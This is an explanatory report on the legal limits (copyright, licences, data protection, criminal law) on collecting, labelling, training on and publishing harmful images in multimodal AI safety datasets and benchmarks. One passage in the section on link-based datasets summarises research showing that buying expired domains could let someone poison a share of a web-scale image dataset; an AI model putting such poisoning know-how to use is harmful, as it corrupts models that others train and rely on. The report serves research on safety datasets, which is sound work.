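# Licensing and legal limits on which harmful examples multimodal safety datasets can contain

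## What safety datasets are for and where the law applies to them

A multimodal safety dataset is a collection of labelled images, usually paired with text, that developers use to train AI systems to handle harmful content or to test how they handle it. The images may show weapons, injuries, hateful symbols or sexual acts, and each label records whether the image breaks a safety policy and often which part. Most of these systems are vision-language models, such as chat assistants that accept photographs. They take images and text as input and answer in text.

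Many of these images are difficult to obtain and keep lawfully. A photographer or news agency may own the picture, the people in it may have rights over its use, and for a few subjects, merely possessing the image is a crime. Copyright, licence terms, data protection law and criminal law therefore limit what a safety dataset can contain, and place even tighter limits on what its makers can publish.

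### Uses of safety data

One use of safety datasets is to train guard models, which are classifiers that judge whether a prompt, image or response breaks a safety policy, usually to screen another system's inputs or outputs. In *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) trained guard models on a dataset they built of 5,466 labelled samples. For each image, the model returns a rating, a category and a short reason. When the team ran it on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs, the model placed about 36,000 in the weapons and drugs category but rated only about 11,000 of those unsafe.

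Training on the labelled images raised the underlying vision-language model's balanced accuracy on the team's own test set from 60.8% to 90.8%, where guessing would give 50%. Performance is lower on other images. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of LlavaGuard had an F1 score of 75.6% on the LlavaGuard test set and 65.7% on a different set of harmful images. The F1 score combines the share of unsafe items caught with the share of alarms that were correct. Part of such a drop can come from test sets that define harm differently, and part from a domain gap, the loss of accuracy when a model trained on one kind of image is tested on another.

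Developers also use safety data to train the vision-language model itself to refuse harmful requests. SPA-VL, which Wang and colleagues list among the main resources, holds about 100,000 preference pairs. Each has an image, a harmful request about it and two answers, one marked as better. For example, a photo of a parked car might come with a request for instructions on breaking into it, and a refusal would be marked as better than an answer that gives them.

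The remaining use is benchmarking, which means giving many models the same test and comparing their answers. *MSTS* (Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) contains 400 test prompts written around 200 photographs. One of them pairs a picture of bleach with the question of whether to drink all of it, so the danger appears only when a model reads the picture and question together. Across ten models available in August 2024, the share of unsafe answers ranged from zero to 14%. *MSTS* classes another 54% of answers from the model with the most unsafe answers as safe by accident, because they showed no grasp of the danger. A low count of unsafe answers is therefore weak evidence of safety in a model that misreads pictures.

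Limits on redistribution, which means giving copies of a dataset's images to others, affect benchmarks most. A benchmark can work with only 200 images, but other researchers need the same 200 for their results to be comparable. Training needs many images (Wang and colleagues used 746,895 separate ones), but a developer can train in private and release the finished model without them.

### Harm categories

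A harm category is one class in a safety policy, such as self-harm or hate, and a taxonomy is the full list of categories with rules for what belongs in each. LlavaGuard's taxonomy is a simple one that its makers designed for images. It has nine categories:

- hate, humiliation and harassment
- violence, harm or cruelty
- sexual content
- nudity
- criminal planning
- weapons or substance abuse
- self-harm
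- animal cruelty
- disasters or emergencies

A tenth label covers images that raise no safety concern. Each category has a guideline listing what an image should not show and what it can show, because a ban on all nudity would also remove medical and educational pictures. Users can move items between the two lists, for example to allow images of cannabis where it is legal.

Other teams divide the field differently. *ProGuard* (2025) has 11 categories and 28 subcategories, MSTS has 40 fine-grained hazards, and SafeAtlas-VL has 15 categories and 55 subcategories. The categories also differ in what they cover. The list on *SafeAtlas-VL*'s Hugging Face page includes risky financial practices and defamation but has no category named for sexual content or self-harm. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, name this lack of a common standard as one of the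 main difficulties of the work, because it makes datasets hard to combine. It also means that counts of "violence" images can't be compared directly across datasets.

### Why images are harder than text

A researcher who needs a sentence about an assault can write one. The sentence is usually lawful, the researcher owns it, and it need not describe anyone real. But the researcher has to source a photograph of an assault, and someone owns its copyright. The victim and the attacker may also both be recognisable.

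Röttger and colleagues wrote every sentence in MSTS themselves, but they had to search for the photographs online, mostly on Wikimedia, and used only images that were free for commercial use. They started from a taxonomy that the industry consortium MLCommons made for text-only models, but left out categories such as child sexual exploitation because testing these with images would create particular legal and ethical risks.

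Child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning sexual imagery of a person under 18, is the extreme case. Kireev, Meier and colleagues (2025) note in *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* that creating, possessing or sharing it is illegal in most jurisdictions. AI-generated CSAM, which is made or altered with a generative model, is illegal in several jurisdictions, including the United Kingdom, whether or not it relates to a real child. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning real or generated intimate pictures of an identifiable person without their consent, raises a separate problem because the picture itself may not show that consent is missing.

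Examples of harms that appear mainly in images are among the hardest to collect. *ProGuard* observes that malicious deception arises mainly in text, while sexual exposure is more common in images. Rules on consent and possession are strictest for sexual images. *SafeVision* (2025), which presents another guard model, reports that the difficulty of collecting harmful data limited the size of its training set. In *ShieldCLIP*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) consider it infeasible to collect real unsafe images at scale, for ethical and practical reasons, and generated theirs instead.

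### Five acts and the law on each

Dataset makers collect images, store them on a server, label them, use them to train or test a model, and sometimes redistribute them. The law applies to each of these acts separately, so it can be legal to train on an image but illegal to redistribute it.

| Act | Copyright | Licence contracts | Data protection | Criminal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Downloading makes a copy | Site terms may forbid bulk downloading | Applies if a person is identifiable | Downloading can be an offence |
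| Holding | Stored copies need permission or an exception | Terms may limit purpose or duration | Applies to storage | Possession can be an offence |
| Labelling | Matters if annotators receive new copies | Terms may bar sharing with contractors | Applies to viewing and use | Annotators may commit an offence too |
| Training | Usually makes further copies | Terms may exclude machine learning | Applies to use | Training presupposes possession |
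| Redistributing | Needs permission or an exception | Often forbidden or conditional | Applies to disclosure | Sharing can be an offence even where possession is not |

Copyright applies from the first download. The law firm Mishcon de Reya quotes the pre-publication version of the U.S. Copyright Office's report on generative AI, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, as finding that compiling a training dataset from copyrighted works "clearly implicates the right of reproduction". According to HHR Art Law (2025), the Office took the same view of training, and most people who commented on the collection stage agreed or did not dispute the point. The copying may still be lawful if a licence or a defence such as fair use covers it. The report deals with models that generate content, and a guard model that only returns a verdict may be in a different position. The Office wrote that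 what a developer does with training data, and why, is "necessarily case-specific".

Licence contracts add conditions that can forbid what copyright law would allow, and these conditions vary by source. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a content moderation benchmark, drew its pool of about 28,000 candidate images from a large open photograph collection, datasets of violence and weapons, an art archive, a stock-photo site and earlier safety datasets. Anyone publishing a selection from such a pool has to check several sets of terms.

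Data protection law covers all five acts. Chapter I of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *General provisions*, defines personal data as any information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly, so a photograph of a recognisable face counts. "Processing" includes collection, storage, consultation, use and dissemination, and the regulation allows it only on a legal ground. According to the European Commission, anonymised data falls outside the law only if the anonymisation is irreversible. Blurring a face may therefore not be enough if a tattoo or a street sign still identifies the person.

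Some developers try to avoid the problem early by filtering images. Wang and colleagues assembled a raw pool of 238 million images, most of them from the web, and then excluded those that their filters flagged for minors, identifiable faces, visible watermarks or clear ownership concerns. They acknowledge that automated filtering on this scale cannot catch everything. Software also needs a copy of an image to inspect it, so the developer has already collected and held the image by the time the filter runs.

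Criminal law mainly restricts possession, and this limits everything else that can be done with an image. It also applies to people who did not choose the images, such as annotators. In *Malicious Image Analysis via Vision-Language Segmentation Fusion* (2025), the university's ethics board found no major concern provided that annotators saw no illegal material such as CSAM. Automatic labelling avoids showing the images to annotators. *SafeVision*, for instance, kept an image only when four vision-language models agreed that it belonged to its category. But somebody still possesses the file, and a developer who labels images with a model on another company's servers also sends that company a copy.

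### Three outcomes for an image

Under these rules, a dataset's makers may publish some images, may hold others but not publish them, and may not hold the rest at all.

The photographs in MSTS can be published. Most have an open licence, which lets anyone copy and share a work, sometimes on conditions such as attribution. The rest are in the public domain or royalty-free.

Developers often hold images without publishing them, for reasons that include copyright, privacy and fear of misuse. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026), a project on image generation, releases prompts and annotations but no copyrighted source images without permission. Singh and colleagues cite both licensing and privacy for the part of their data that they cannot release. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) withholds a set of photographs labelled for the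 presence of children, so that nobody can use it to check tools built for abuse.

Dataset creators often compromise by publishing links instead of images. Kireev and colleagues labelled 10,000 ordinary web images according to whether they show a child, and released the web address, caption and label of each. Each user then downloads the pictures and becomes responsible for that copying. However, links stop working over time. The images came from an older collection of 3.3 million links, and when the team tried to download all of it in September 2024, only about 68% of the pictures were still available. If a benchmark loses images at that rate, people who download it at different times will be testing on different sets of images.

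Other teams release the images but ask users to apply. To get SafeAtlas-VL, users must complete a form that commits them to lawful research, evaluation or education, and Poppi and colleagues plan controlled access for their dataset. A form may deter misuse, but approved users still receive copies, so the makers need the same rights under copyright law as for an open download, unless a licence or an exception treats restricted sharing differently.

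Images in the same harm category can have different legal status. LlavaGuard's category of sexual content could include a licensed photograph of consenting adults, which a dataset may be able to publish. It could also include non-consensual intimate imagery, whose legal status varies between countries, and child sexual abuse material, which almost nobody may legally hold. A dataset can therefore report many images in a category but have none of the kind that matters most.

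Developers use substitutes for images they are not allowed to hold. One is the perceptual hash, a short code computed from an image that changes little when someone resizes or recompresses the image. Kireev and colleagues published such codes so that users could check their downloads. A list of hashes of known illegal or banned images lets a company recognise those images without holding them. Synthetic images, made with a generative model or rendering software rather than a camera, can fill some gaps, but synthetic CSAM is often illegal too. Researchers can also study a proxy concept, a lawful subject with a structure similar to the illegal one, as the study of concept filtering did with pictures of children wearing glasses. A few bodies have permission to hold illegal material, and some countries have or plan a testing defence, a legal rule that protects approved people from prosecution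 for handling such material when they test systems.

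## Copyright: why many harmful images can be used but not published

Copyright law treats training a guard model on a photograph differently from publishing that photograph in a benchmark, because an owner has separate rights over copying a work, distributing it and showing it in public. The exceptions that AI developers rely on mostly cover copying and give much less protection for publication.

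### Who owns harmful images

Whatever a photograph shows, the copyright usually belongs to the person who took it, or to their employer if they took it as part of their job. Many war photographs belong to news agencies or freelance photographers, who earn income by licensing them. Someone who takes an intimate selfie owns the copyright, and keeps it after a stranger posts the picture online. If a partner took the picture, the partner owns the copyright, even though the person shown has more to lose from its publication.

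A meme can have several owners. Its maker may own the caption and edits while a film studio owns the underlying frame, so the maker's permission is not enough. Owners of explicit material also sue. According to Law360's *Meta Must Face Porn Studio's IP Suit Over AI Training*, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a suit that accuses Meta of downloading a porn studio's films to train generative models.

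Posting a picture on social media does not give up the copyright. The user grants the platform a licence, but that licence gives no rights to a researcher who downloads the picture. Some pictures, such as photographs of self-harm, may come from abandoned or anonymous accounts, and the researcher may then have nobody to ask for permission.

In the United States, an owner who registered a work before the infringement can claim statutory damages without proving any loss, normally at least $750 per work. For a benchmark of 200 registered photographs, that minimum comes to $150,000. News agencies and studios are much more likely than people who take selfies to register their pictures, so the financial risk depends heavily on where the images came from.

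### Fair use: a private classifier and a public benchmark

Fair use is a US defence that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the work's market. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), a dispute over a photograph of Prince, the Supreme Court explained that the same copying may be fair for one purpose but not for another. A team that trains a classifier on images and then publishes them therefore needs a defence for both the training and the publication. The rulings so far concern related uses, not safety datasets, so they can be applied only by analogy.

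Developers who train a classifier on a news photograph have a strong argument that their purpose differs from the photograph's original one. A news agency sells the photograph to inform readers, while a guard model learns a pattern from it and returns only a verdict. In *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009), a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument from a plagiarism-detection company that stored students' essays to compare new essays against them. A benchmark also has a new purpose, since researchers use it to test models, but its users receive the photograph itself and can look at it or reprint it as a newspaper reader or editor would.

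The best precedent for publishing is *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), in which an appeals court found that Google's thumbnails of nude photographs were probably fair use because they pointed searchers to information. But the thumbnails were much smaller than the originals, and a benchmark usually needs images detailed enough for a model to recognise a wound or read a caption. The trade group Copyright Alliance (2026) argues in a court brief that the image-search cases do not excuse AI training.

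The nature of the work affects training on an image and publishing it similarly. Courts protect creative works more than factual ones, which slightly helps a team that uses news photographs. They also protect the owner's choice of whether to publish. This makes fair use harder to claim for a leaked selfie, and publishing the selfie in a benchmark interferes with that choice far more than training on it does.

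Training on an image and publishing it both normally involve copying the whole image, but courts also consider how much of it reaches the public. In the district court's ruling in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, Judge Stephanos Bibas found that this factor and the nature of the work favored the developer, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler. Users of the developer's legal search tool never saw the copied text. Users of a guard model never see its training photographs either, but a public benchmark shows the whole image to anyone who uses it.

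The effect on the market usually matters most. A newspaper is unlikely to cancel its photo subscription because a guard model exists, but it might download a free copy of a picture it would otherwise pay for. A benchmark of 200 pictures would cost an agency little, but courts ask what would happen if everyone did the same. The owner of an amateur picture that nobody would buy has a weaker argument on this factor, although the person shown may have a separate privacy claim.

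Judges disagree about whether a lost fee for training counts as market harm. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the district court in *Ross* found that the effect on a potential market for AI training data was enough. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this kind of claim as circular, because an owner can always say that the disputed use should have earned a fee. The Copyright Alliance says that robust licensing markets for training already exist. If courts agree, private training on agency photographs becomes harder to defend, because agencies can show that they sell licenses for that use.

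Publishing a complete work can still be fair use in special circumstances. Law360's *3rd Circuit* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court found an online platform likely to succeed in its fair use defense for copying building codes. But the public needs to read building codes because governments write them into law, and no comparable reason applies to an agency's war photographs.

Fair use also may not help a researcher who has to break copy protection to get an image, such as a frame from an encrypted film. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy explains that the Copyright Office refused researchers an exemption for work on AI trustworthiness. Breaking such protection for purposes other than security probably remains unlawful, whatever the researcher then does with the frame.

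### What US courts have decided

Three US rulings deal directly with copying for training. None approves giving the training data to others.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training a chatbot on books was fair use, but that building a library from pirated copies was not. He also approved the company's scanning of printed books it had bought, noting that the scans had stayed inside the company. The case ended in a $1.5 billion settlement, which another judge gave final approval in July 2026, so no appeals court will review Alsup's reasoning. AP (2026) reports a payment of about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. For dataset makers, the ruling suggests that a team that takes images from a pirate site may infringe copyright before training begins, even if its purpose is good.

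*Kadrey v. Meta* is closer to the question of sharing. In June 2025 Judge Chhabria held that Meta's training on books by 13 authors was fair use. Because the use was highly transformative, the authors "needed to win decisively on the fourth factor", the market effect, and they had too little evidence (quoted by the lawyer Barry Sookman, 2025). Chhabria thought other authors might win by showing that AI-written books would flood the market. That argument has little force against a guard model, which produces no pictures that could compete with the originals.

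The claim in *Kadrey* that Meta shared books is still undecided. Meta downloaded books over BitTorrent, where users normally upload pieces of a file to one another while downloading it. Meta argues that any uploading was "part-and-parcel" of a fair use, according to Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can’t Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta’s Seeding Defense*. The plaintiffs point out that a Meta engineer wrote a script to prevent one form of uploading. Expert evidence was due to close on 20 November 2026, followed by arguments for judgment, according to a timetable in AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc* (2026). Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs cannot yet appeal the training decision because Chhabria wants the appeals court to receive it together with related cases.

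Even a win for Meta would help benchmark makers only a little, because Meta says it shared books as a side effect of getting them, whereas benchmark makers share pictures because other people want copies.

The developer lost the third case, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. Ross built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, taking many of the questions from Westlaw headnotes, which are short summaries of legal points written by Thomson Reuters editors. On 29 September 2026 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit held that Ross's use of the headnotes was not fair use. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the court that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose.

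Ross's system was not generative, so the ruling shows that the developer of a guard model that only classifies cannot rely on that fact alone. But a guard model does not compete with a war photograph. Ross's position is closer to that of a company that copies a rival's labels and written explanations to train a competing guard model. Those annotations serve much the same purpose as the headnotes, and the rival may sell them. Ross also did not dispute on appeal that it was responsible for its contractor's copying, which is a warning to developers who outsource data collection.

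Ross has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). Another important ruling may come from New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is considering whether OpenAI's training on books and news articles was fair use. Stein accepted 56 outside briefs on 6 November (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

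### The European Union and the United Kingdom

European copyright law has specific exceptions rather than a general fair use defence. Two of them cover text and data mining, which the EU's 2019 copyright directive defines as automated analysis of digital material to generate information such as patterns and correlations. Training a classifier fits that definition fairly well. UK law has an older, narrower exception in section 29A of its Copyright, Designs and Patents Act.

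| Rule | Who may copy | Purpose | Can the owner opt out? | Sharing the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 3 | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Scientific research | No | Not covered |
| EU Article 4 | Anyone | Any | Yes | Not covered |
| UK section 29A | Anyone | Non-commercial research | No | Infringes without the owner's permission |

All three rules require lawful access to the work, so they do not cover someone who bypasses a paywall. A university working under Article 3 can store its copies securely to verify its results, and a website's terms cannot override that right. A company working under Article 4 can keep its copies only as long as the text and data mining requires, which is awkward if it wants to test each new model on the same images for years.

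To opt out under Article 4, an owner has to reserve the right in an appropriate way, which for online material means a machine-readable one. NVIDIA says in a public summary of the training data for one of its vision-language models that it follows rights reservations in robots.txt, the file where websites leave instructions for automated visitors, and removes items whose metadata carries a usable reservation. Neither method will catch a picture that somebody has copied from an agency's site to a forum without the metadata, which is how harmful images often circulate.

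The main court case on these exceptions is *Kneschke v. LAION*. LAION, a German non-profit, built a large public list of web addresses and descriptions of images. It downloaded each image to check that the description matched. Robert Kneschke, a photographer, sued over a watermarked preview from a stock agency whose terms prohibited automated downloading. A Hamburg court dismissed the claim in September 2024 under the research exception. The city's higher court dismissed his appeal in December 2025. It found that the general exception applied too, because the agency's terms were written in ordinary language and did not count as a machine-readable reservation when LAION made the copy in 2021. It allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

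The Hamburg rulings help teams that download images to label or filter them. They do not settle whether LAION could have published the images, because it published only their web addresses. They also concern preparing a dataset, so later training on it remains open to dispute.

British courts have not decided whether training needs permission. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the photo agency sued the maker of an image generator but dropped its main training claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. The High Court ruled in November 2025 that the finished model was not an "infringing copy", since it did not store Getty's pictures. In December it gave Getty permission to appeal on that point. If the ruling stands, a British company can probably import a guard model trained abroad on agency photographs without infringing copyright. The ruling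 does not protect anyone who imports the photographs themselves.

A British company that wants to train in the UK is in a weaker position, because section 29A does not cover commercial research. The UK also has fair dealing exceptions, but they are narrower than fair use. The one for reporting current events expressly excludes photographs, so news value does not make it legal to republish a war photograph without permission.

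### Publishing addresses instead of images

Users of datasets that publish links, like the one by Kireev and colleagues, make the copies themselves. Each row holds a web address or, for social media, a post ID, and the user runs a program that requests every item from the original website or through the platform's data service. The user needs a copyright exception or permission for each new copy.

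A link can still infringe copyright in the EU. In *GS Media* (2016), a case about leaked *Playboy* photographs, the EU's Court of Justice held that linking to unlawfully posted works can count as communicating them to the public if the person linking knows, or should know, that the posting was unlawful. The court presumes this knowledge when someone links for profit. A dataset of links to leaked intimate pictures or pirated film frames would therefore carry some of the same risk as the images. A list of links also doesn't protect users from downloading criminal material, as later discoveries in a LAION dataset showed.

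Links to social media posts stop working over time, as the web links in Kireev and colleagues' source collection did. Posts disappear when users delete them, close their accounts or are suspended. *Tweets Are Forever* (Almuhimedi et al., 2013) followed about 292,000 Twitter users for a week and counted 1.6 million deleted tweets, around 2.4% of the total. *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets* (Zubiaga, 2018) tried to re-collect 30 datasets that were up to four years old. Older datasets had fewer tweets remaining, but the text of those tweets still largely represented the original.

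That reassuring result does not hold for sensitive subjects. *Nonrandom Tweet Mortality and Data Access Restrictions* (Küpfer, 2024) found that sensitive datasets lost notably more tweets than others. When Küpfer repeated part of an earlier study of violent tweets with the posts that remained, the results differed significantly. *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies* (Elmas, 2023) found that datasets on controversial topics were more prone to loss, mainly because of account suspensions. It also found that in datasets on less controversial topics, potentially harmful posts were less likely to survive than other posts.

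These studies measured posts and their text, not images separately, but an image attached to a deleted post normally becomes unavailable with it. Moderation makes the problem worse for safety research because platforms try to remove posts that break their rules, which are the posts a safety dataset needs.

When a benchmark loses a larger share of its hateful posts than its harmless ones, a model's score can change even if the model stays the same. Suppose a benchmark has 100 hateful posts and 100 harmless ones, and a classifier catches 80 of the hateful posts while wrongly flagging ten harmless ones. Its F1 score is 84.2%. If half of the hateful posts and a fifth of the harmless ones then disappear at random within each group, the classifier catches 40 of the remaining 50 hateful posts and wrongly flags eight of the remaining 80 harmless ones, so its F1 score falls to 81.6%. Real deletions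 probably aren't random. If moderators remove the most obvious hate first, the remaining posts are harder to classify and the score falls further.

Some addresses still work but now lead to different content. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) found that $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in one large dataset that contains only image addresses. Publishing a perceptual hash with each address lets users detect most replacements, but it doesn't recover the original images.

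Platforms can also close off access. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data service in 2023, so researchers have had to pay or find another lawful way to get posts they could once collect for free using a list of IDs.

### Access on request and withheld images

Access on request avoids this decay because every approved user gets the same files for as long as the team maintains the dataset. An applicant typically states who they are and why they want the data, then signs an agreement not to pass it on. The team checks the application and sends a download link.

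In the US, limiting access to researchers would strengthen a fair use defence, because there would be fewer copies that could replace a paid licence and the research purpose would be clearer. But an access agreement binds only the people who sign it, and a photo agency whose pictures leak can still sue the team that released the dataset.

German law lets non-commercial researchers share mined copies with a defined group for joint research, or with individual outsiders who check the quality of the work. They must end that access when the research or check is finished. This rule could cover a partner university or a reviewer who needs to inspect a benchmark, but it is poorly suited to a download form that stays open for years to any qualified applicant. In the UK, section 29A does not allow a transfer even to one colleague at another institution unless the copyright owner agrees.

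If none of these routes works, a team can publish part of its data and withhold the rest. Singh and colleagues wanted to release their guard model's training data under permissive licences, but 99% of the images in the human-labelled part were real photographs or text on plain backgrounds, drawn from internal and external sources with different licence restrictions. They acknowledge that withholding some of the data limits how far others can reproduce the work. An outsider who trains on the public portion and gets a weaker model can't easily tell whether the method or the missing photographs are the cause.

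A benchmark team can keep the images on its own server and run other people's models there. Because it doesn't distribute the images, it needs a legal defence only for its own copying. This works for models that developers release for download. If a company keeps its model private, either the team would have to send copies of the images to the company's online service, or the company would have to send the team its model.

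## Open licences and stock-photo terms: what a public dataset can include

Dataset makers can avoid most copyright disputes by using images whose owners have agreed to let others use them. The main sources are openly licensed photographs, many of them on Wikimedia Commons, and stock libraries, which sell permission to use pictures. An open licence lets a team publish the image files but doesn't show that the people pictured agreed to this use. Stock libraries often have signed agreements from their models, but their standard terms forbid most of what the makers of a safety dataset need to do with the images.

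### What Creative Commons licences permit

Creative Commons, a US non-profit, publishes standard licences that photographers can attach to their work. Anyone who follows the licence's conditions may use the picture without asking permission.

| Licence | What others may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| CC0 | Copy, change and share for any purpose | None |
| CC BY | Copy, change and share for any purpose | Credit the photographer, link to the licence and say whether the picture has changed |
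| CC BY-SA | Copy, change and share for any purpose | As for CC BY, and publish any adapted version under the same or a compatible licence |
| CC BY-NC | Copy, change and share for non-commercial purposes | As for CC BY |

With CC0, the owner gives up copyright as far as the law allows. Some other Creative Commons licences forbid sharing altered versions, so a benchmark could include a picture under one of these licences, but the licence does not permit publishing a copy with a caption written across it.

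Dataset publishers usually give credit in a file that lists the photographer, source and licence of every image. This is easy for 200 images but much harder for 100,000. Anyone who fails to give credit loses permission to use the image, although version 4.0 of the Creative Commons licences restores it if they correct the mistake within 30 days of discovering it.

Creative Commons defines a non-commercial use as one not primarily intended for commercial advantage or payment. Whether a use qualifies depends on its purpose, not on whether the user is a university or a company. However, a company that trains a guard model for a paid product would struggle to meet this definition and would have to rely on fair use or another exception instead.

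### Mixing licences in one dataset

A dataset can include pictures under different licences if each picture stays a separate file. The share-alike condition in CC BY-SA applies to adaptations of a picture, not to a collection that includes it, so one CC BY-SA photograph doesn't change the terms for the rest. The dataset's makers can choose any licence for the prompts and labels they wrote, but they can't relicense other people's photographs. A dataset page that names only one licence, such as CC BY, can therefore mislead a company into building a product with pictures whose owners allowed only non-commercial use.

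Mixing licences causes more trouble when someone combines pictures into a single image. A collage of a CC BY-SA picture and a non-commercial share-alike picture would have to be released under both licences, which contradict each other, so nobody can publish it under either. Writing a caption onto a CC BY-SA photograph probably also creates an adaptation, so the resulting meme would need the same licence. Storing a question about the photograph in a separate text field probably doesn't create an adaptation.

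### What an open licence leaves uncleared

Photographers can license only the rights they own. Creative Commons licences come without any warranty, and if someone uploads a news agency's picture and labels it CC BY, the label gives nobody permission to use it.

The people in a picture also have rights that the photographer can't give away. These include privacy and, in many US states, a right of publicity, which lets people control commercial use of their name or likeness. In 2007 Virgin Mobile's Australian company took a CC BY photograph of a Texas teenager from Flickr and used it in an advertisement with a mocking slogan. The photographer's licence allowed commercial use, but the girl had never agreed to appear in an advertisement, and her family sued. A federal court in Texas dismissed the claim against the Australian company for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether the advertisement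 broke the law.

In 2019 IBM released labels for about a million openly licensed Flickr photographs to help researchers make face recognition more accurate across different groups of people. Two Illinois residents whose pictures were among them sued under the state's biometric privacy law.

The older version 3.0 of CC BY and CC BY-SA, which still covers many pictures on Wikimedia, forbids changes that would damage the photographer's honour or reputation. A photographer might reasonably object to a portrait being republished with a racist caption, even if the dataset labels it as hateful.

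### MSTS: ordinary photographs with open licences

Röttger and colleagues used mostly openly licensed photographs in the MSTS test suite. Of the 200 pictures, 33 are under CC BY, 88 under CC BY-SA and 33 under CC0, and the other 46 are in the public domain or royalty-free. Anyone who republishes the set has to credit the photographers of at least the 121 CC BY and CC BY-SA pictures.

The images in the set are all plain photographs of objects or people that someone could have taken with a phone. A photograph of a gun is easy to find under an open licence, and it becomes a safety test when the user asks about taking the gun on a plane. But the set can't be used to test whether a model detects an image that is harmful on its own, such as a photograph of a severe injury.

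Some prompts also raise the consent problem. One pairs a photograph of a person with a statement that the user is going to shoot them. The photographer's licence allows this use, but it doesn't show that the person in the picture agreed to it.

Open licences don't help with the most restricted categories, because a photographer's permission can't make an illegal image legal to possess. Röttger and colleagues started from a text-only taxonomy of seven hazard categories and kept four: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, and suicide and self-harm. Child sexual exploitation was among the three they left out, for the legal and ethical reasons described earlier.

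### Nemotron 3.5: searching approved sources

NVIDIA's dataset for its Nemotron 3.5 guard model shows what happens when a larger project limits annotators to images it has already approved. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) lists the sources of real images as internal company data, Wikimedia and the safe images from an earlier NVIDIA dataset. Singh and colleagues describe three ways of collecting examples from approved sources:

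- **Matching a caption:** Software wrote a prompt and a caption describing a suitable picture, and the annotator searched the approved sources for one that matched. If nothing did, the annotator could skip the example or choose another picture that fitted the context.
- **Writing a prompt for a supplied picture:** The annotator received a set of real images, discarded those that didn't suit the target harm category and wrote a prompt for each of the others.
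- **Starting from nothing:** The annotator chose a category, found a picture in the approved sources and wrote the prompt. The team used this method when ready-made prompts or captions were poor or unavailable.

In each case, three vision-language models then produced a candidate answer, and the annotator labelled the prompt, picture and answer for safety. Reviewers sent back any labels they thought were wrong, and a final audit checked a random 10% of the annotations.

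Annotators completed about 25 to 30% fewer examples in the same time when matching pictures to captions than when writing prompts for supplied pictures. Matching captions had looked like the most efficient method because the annotator only had to find a picture, but annotators had difficulty finding pictures that fitted and often had to use a different one.

These substitutions affect both what the dataset contains and how long it takes to make. A team can write captions for every part of its safety policy, but the finished examples will lean towards scenes that the approved sources include. Ordinary scenes are probably easier to find there than rare or violent ones. NVIDIA also told annotators to skip very graphic images to protect themselves, which removed some of the most severe examples even where the company could lawfully use them.

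The sourcing rules produced realistic pictures. Of the human-labelled images, 99% are real photographs or text on plain backgrounds. Singh and colleagues criticise two older datasets, VLGuard and MM-SafetyBench, for relying on synthetic images that are often blurry and lack cultural detail. However, they tested how well their model handles harmful images on those same two datasets, where it had F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.71, compared with 0.75 and 0.61 for the best competing models. These are clear improvements, but they don't show how much the real photographs helped, or how well the model would do on other real photographs.

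Singh and colleagues warn that a dataset drawn from a few approved sources may overrepresent certain image styles, regions, groups of people, document formats and everyday settings. As a result, the model may block too much content about some communities and miss harm in less familiar cultural settings. Outsiders can't fully check this because the team withheld some of its evaluation examples.

### What stock libraries forbid

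Stock libraries solve part of the consent problem because the models in many of their posed pictures have signed releases that allow commercial use. But the libraries also promise models and photographers some protection from embarrassing uses, and their standard terms now restrict AI use. The table compares Getty Images' *Content License Agreement* (2026) with Adobe's (2026) terms for Adobe Stock.

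| Use | Getty Images | Adobe Stock |
|---|---|---|
| Defamatory, pornographic or unlawful | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Hateful or offensive | Forbidden if it promotes violence or hatred | Forbidden if a reasonable person could find it offensive |
| Unflattering or controversial | Allowed with a notice that the person is a model | Forbidden if a reasonable person could see it that way |
| Letting others download the picture as a separate file | Forbidden | Generally forbidden |
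| Training or testing AI | Needs written permission and an extra fee | Forbidden |

Suppose a team licenses a portrait of a woman in a headscarf, adds a caption that insults Muslims and labels the result as hateful. The team could argue that this doesn't break Getty's rule against promoting hatred, because the meme is being used to help detect it. The team would still need to state that the picture is illustrative and the woman is a model. If that notice appeared only on the hateful memes, a classifier could learn to detect the notice instead of the hate. A notice wouldn't help under Adobe's terms, because the meme is offensive whoever posed for it. Adobe's examples of forbidden uses also include implying a mental or physical impairment, which would rule out many memes that mock disabled people.

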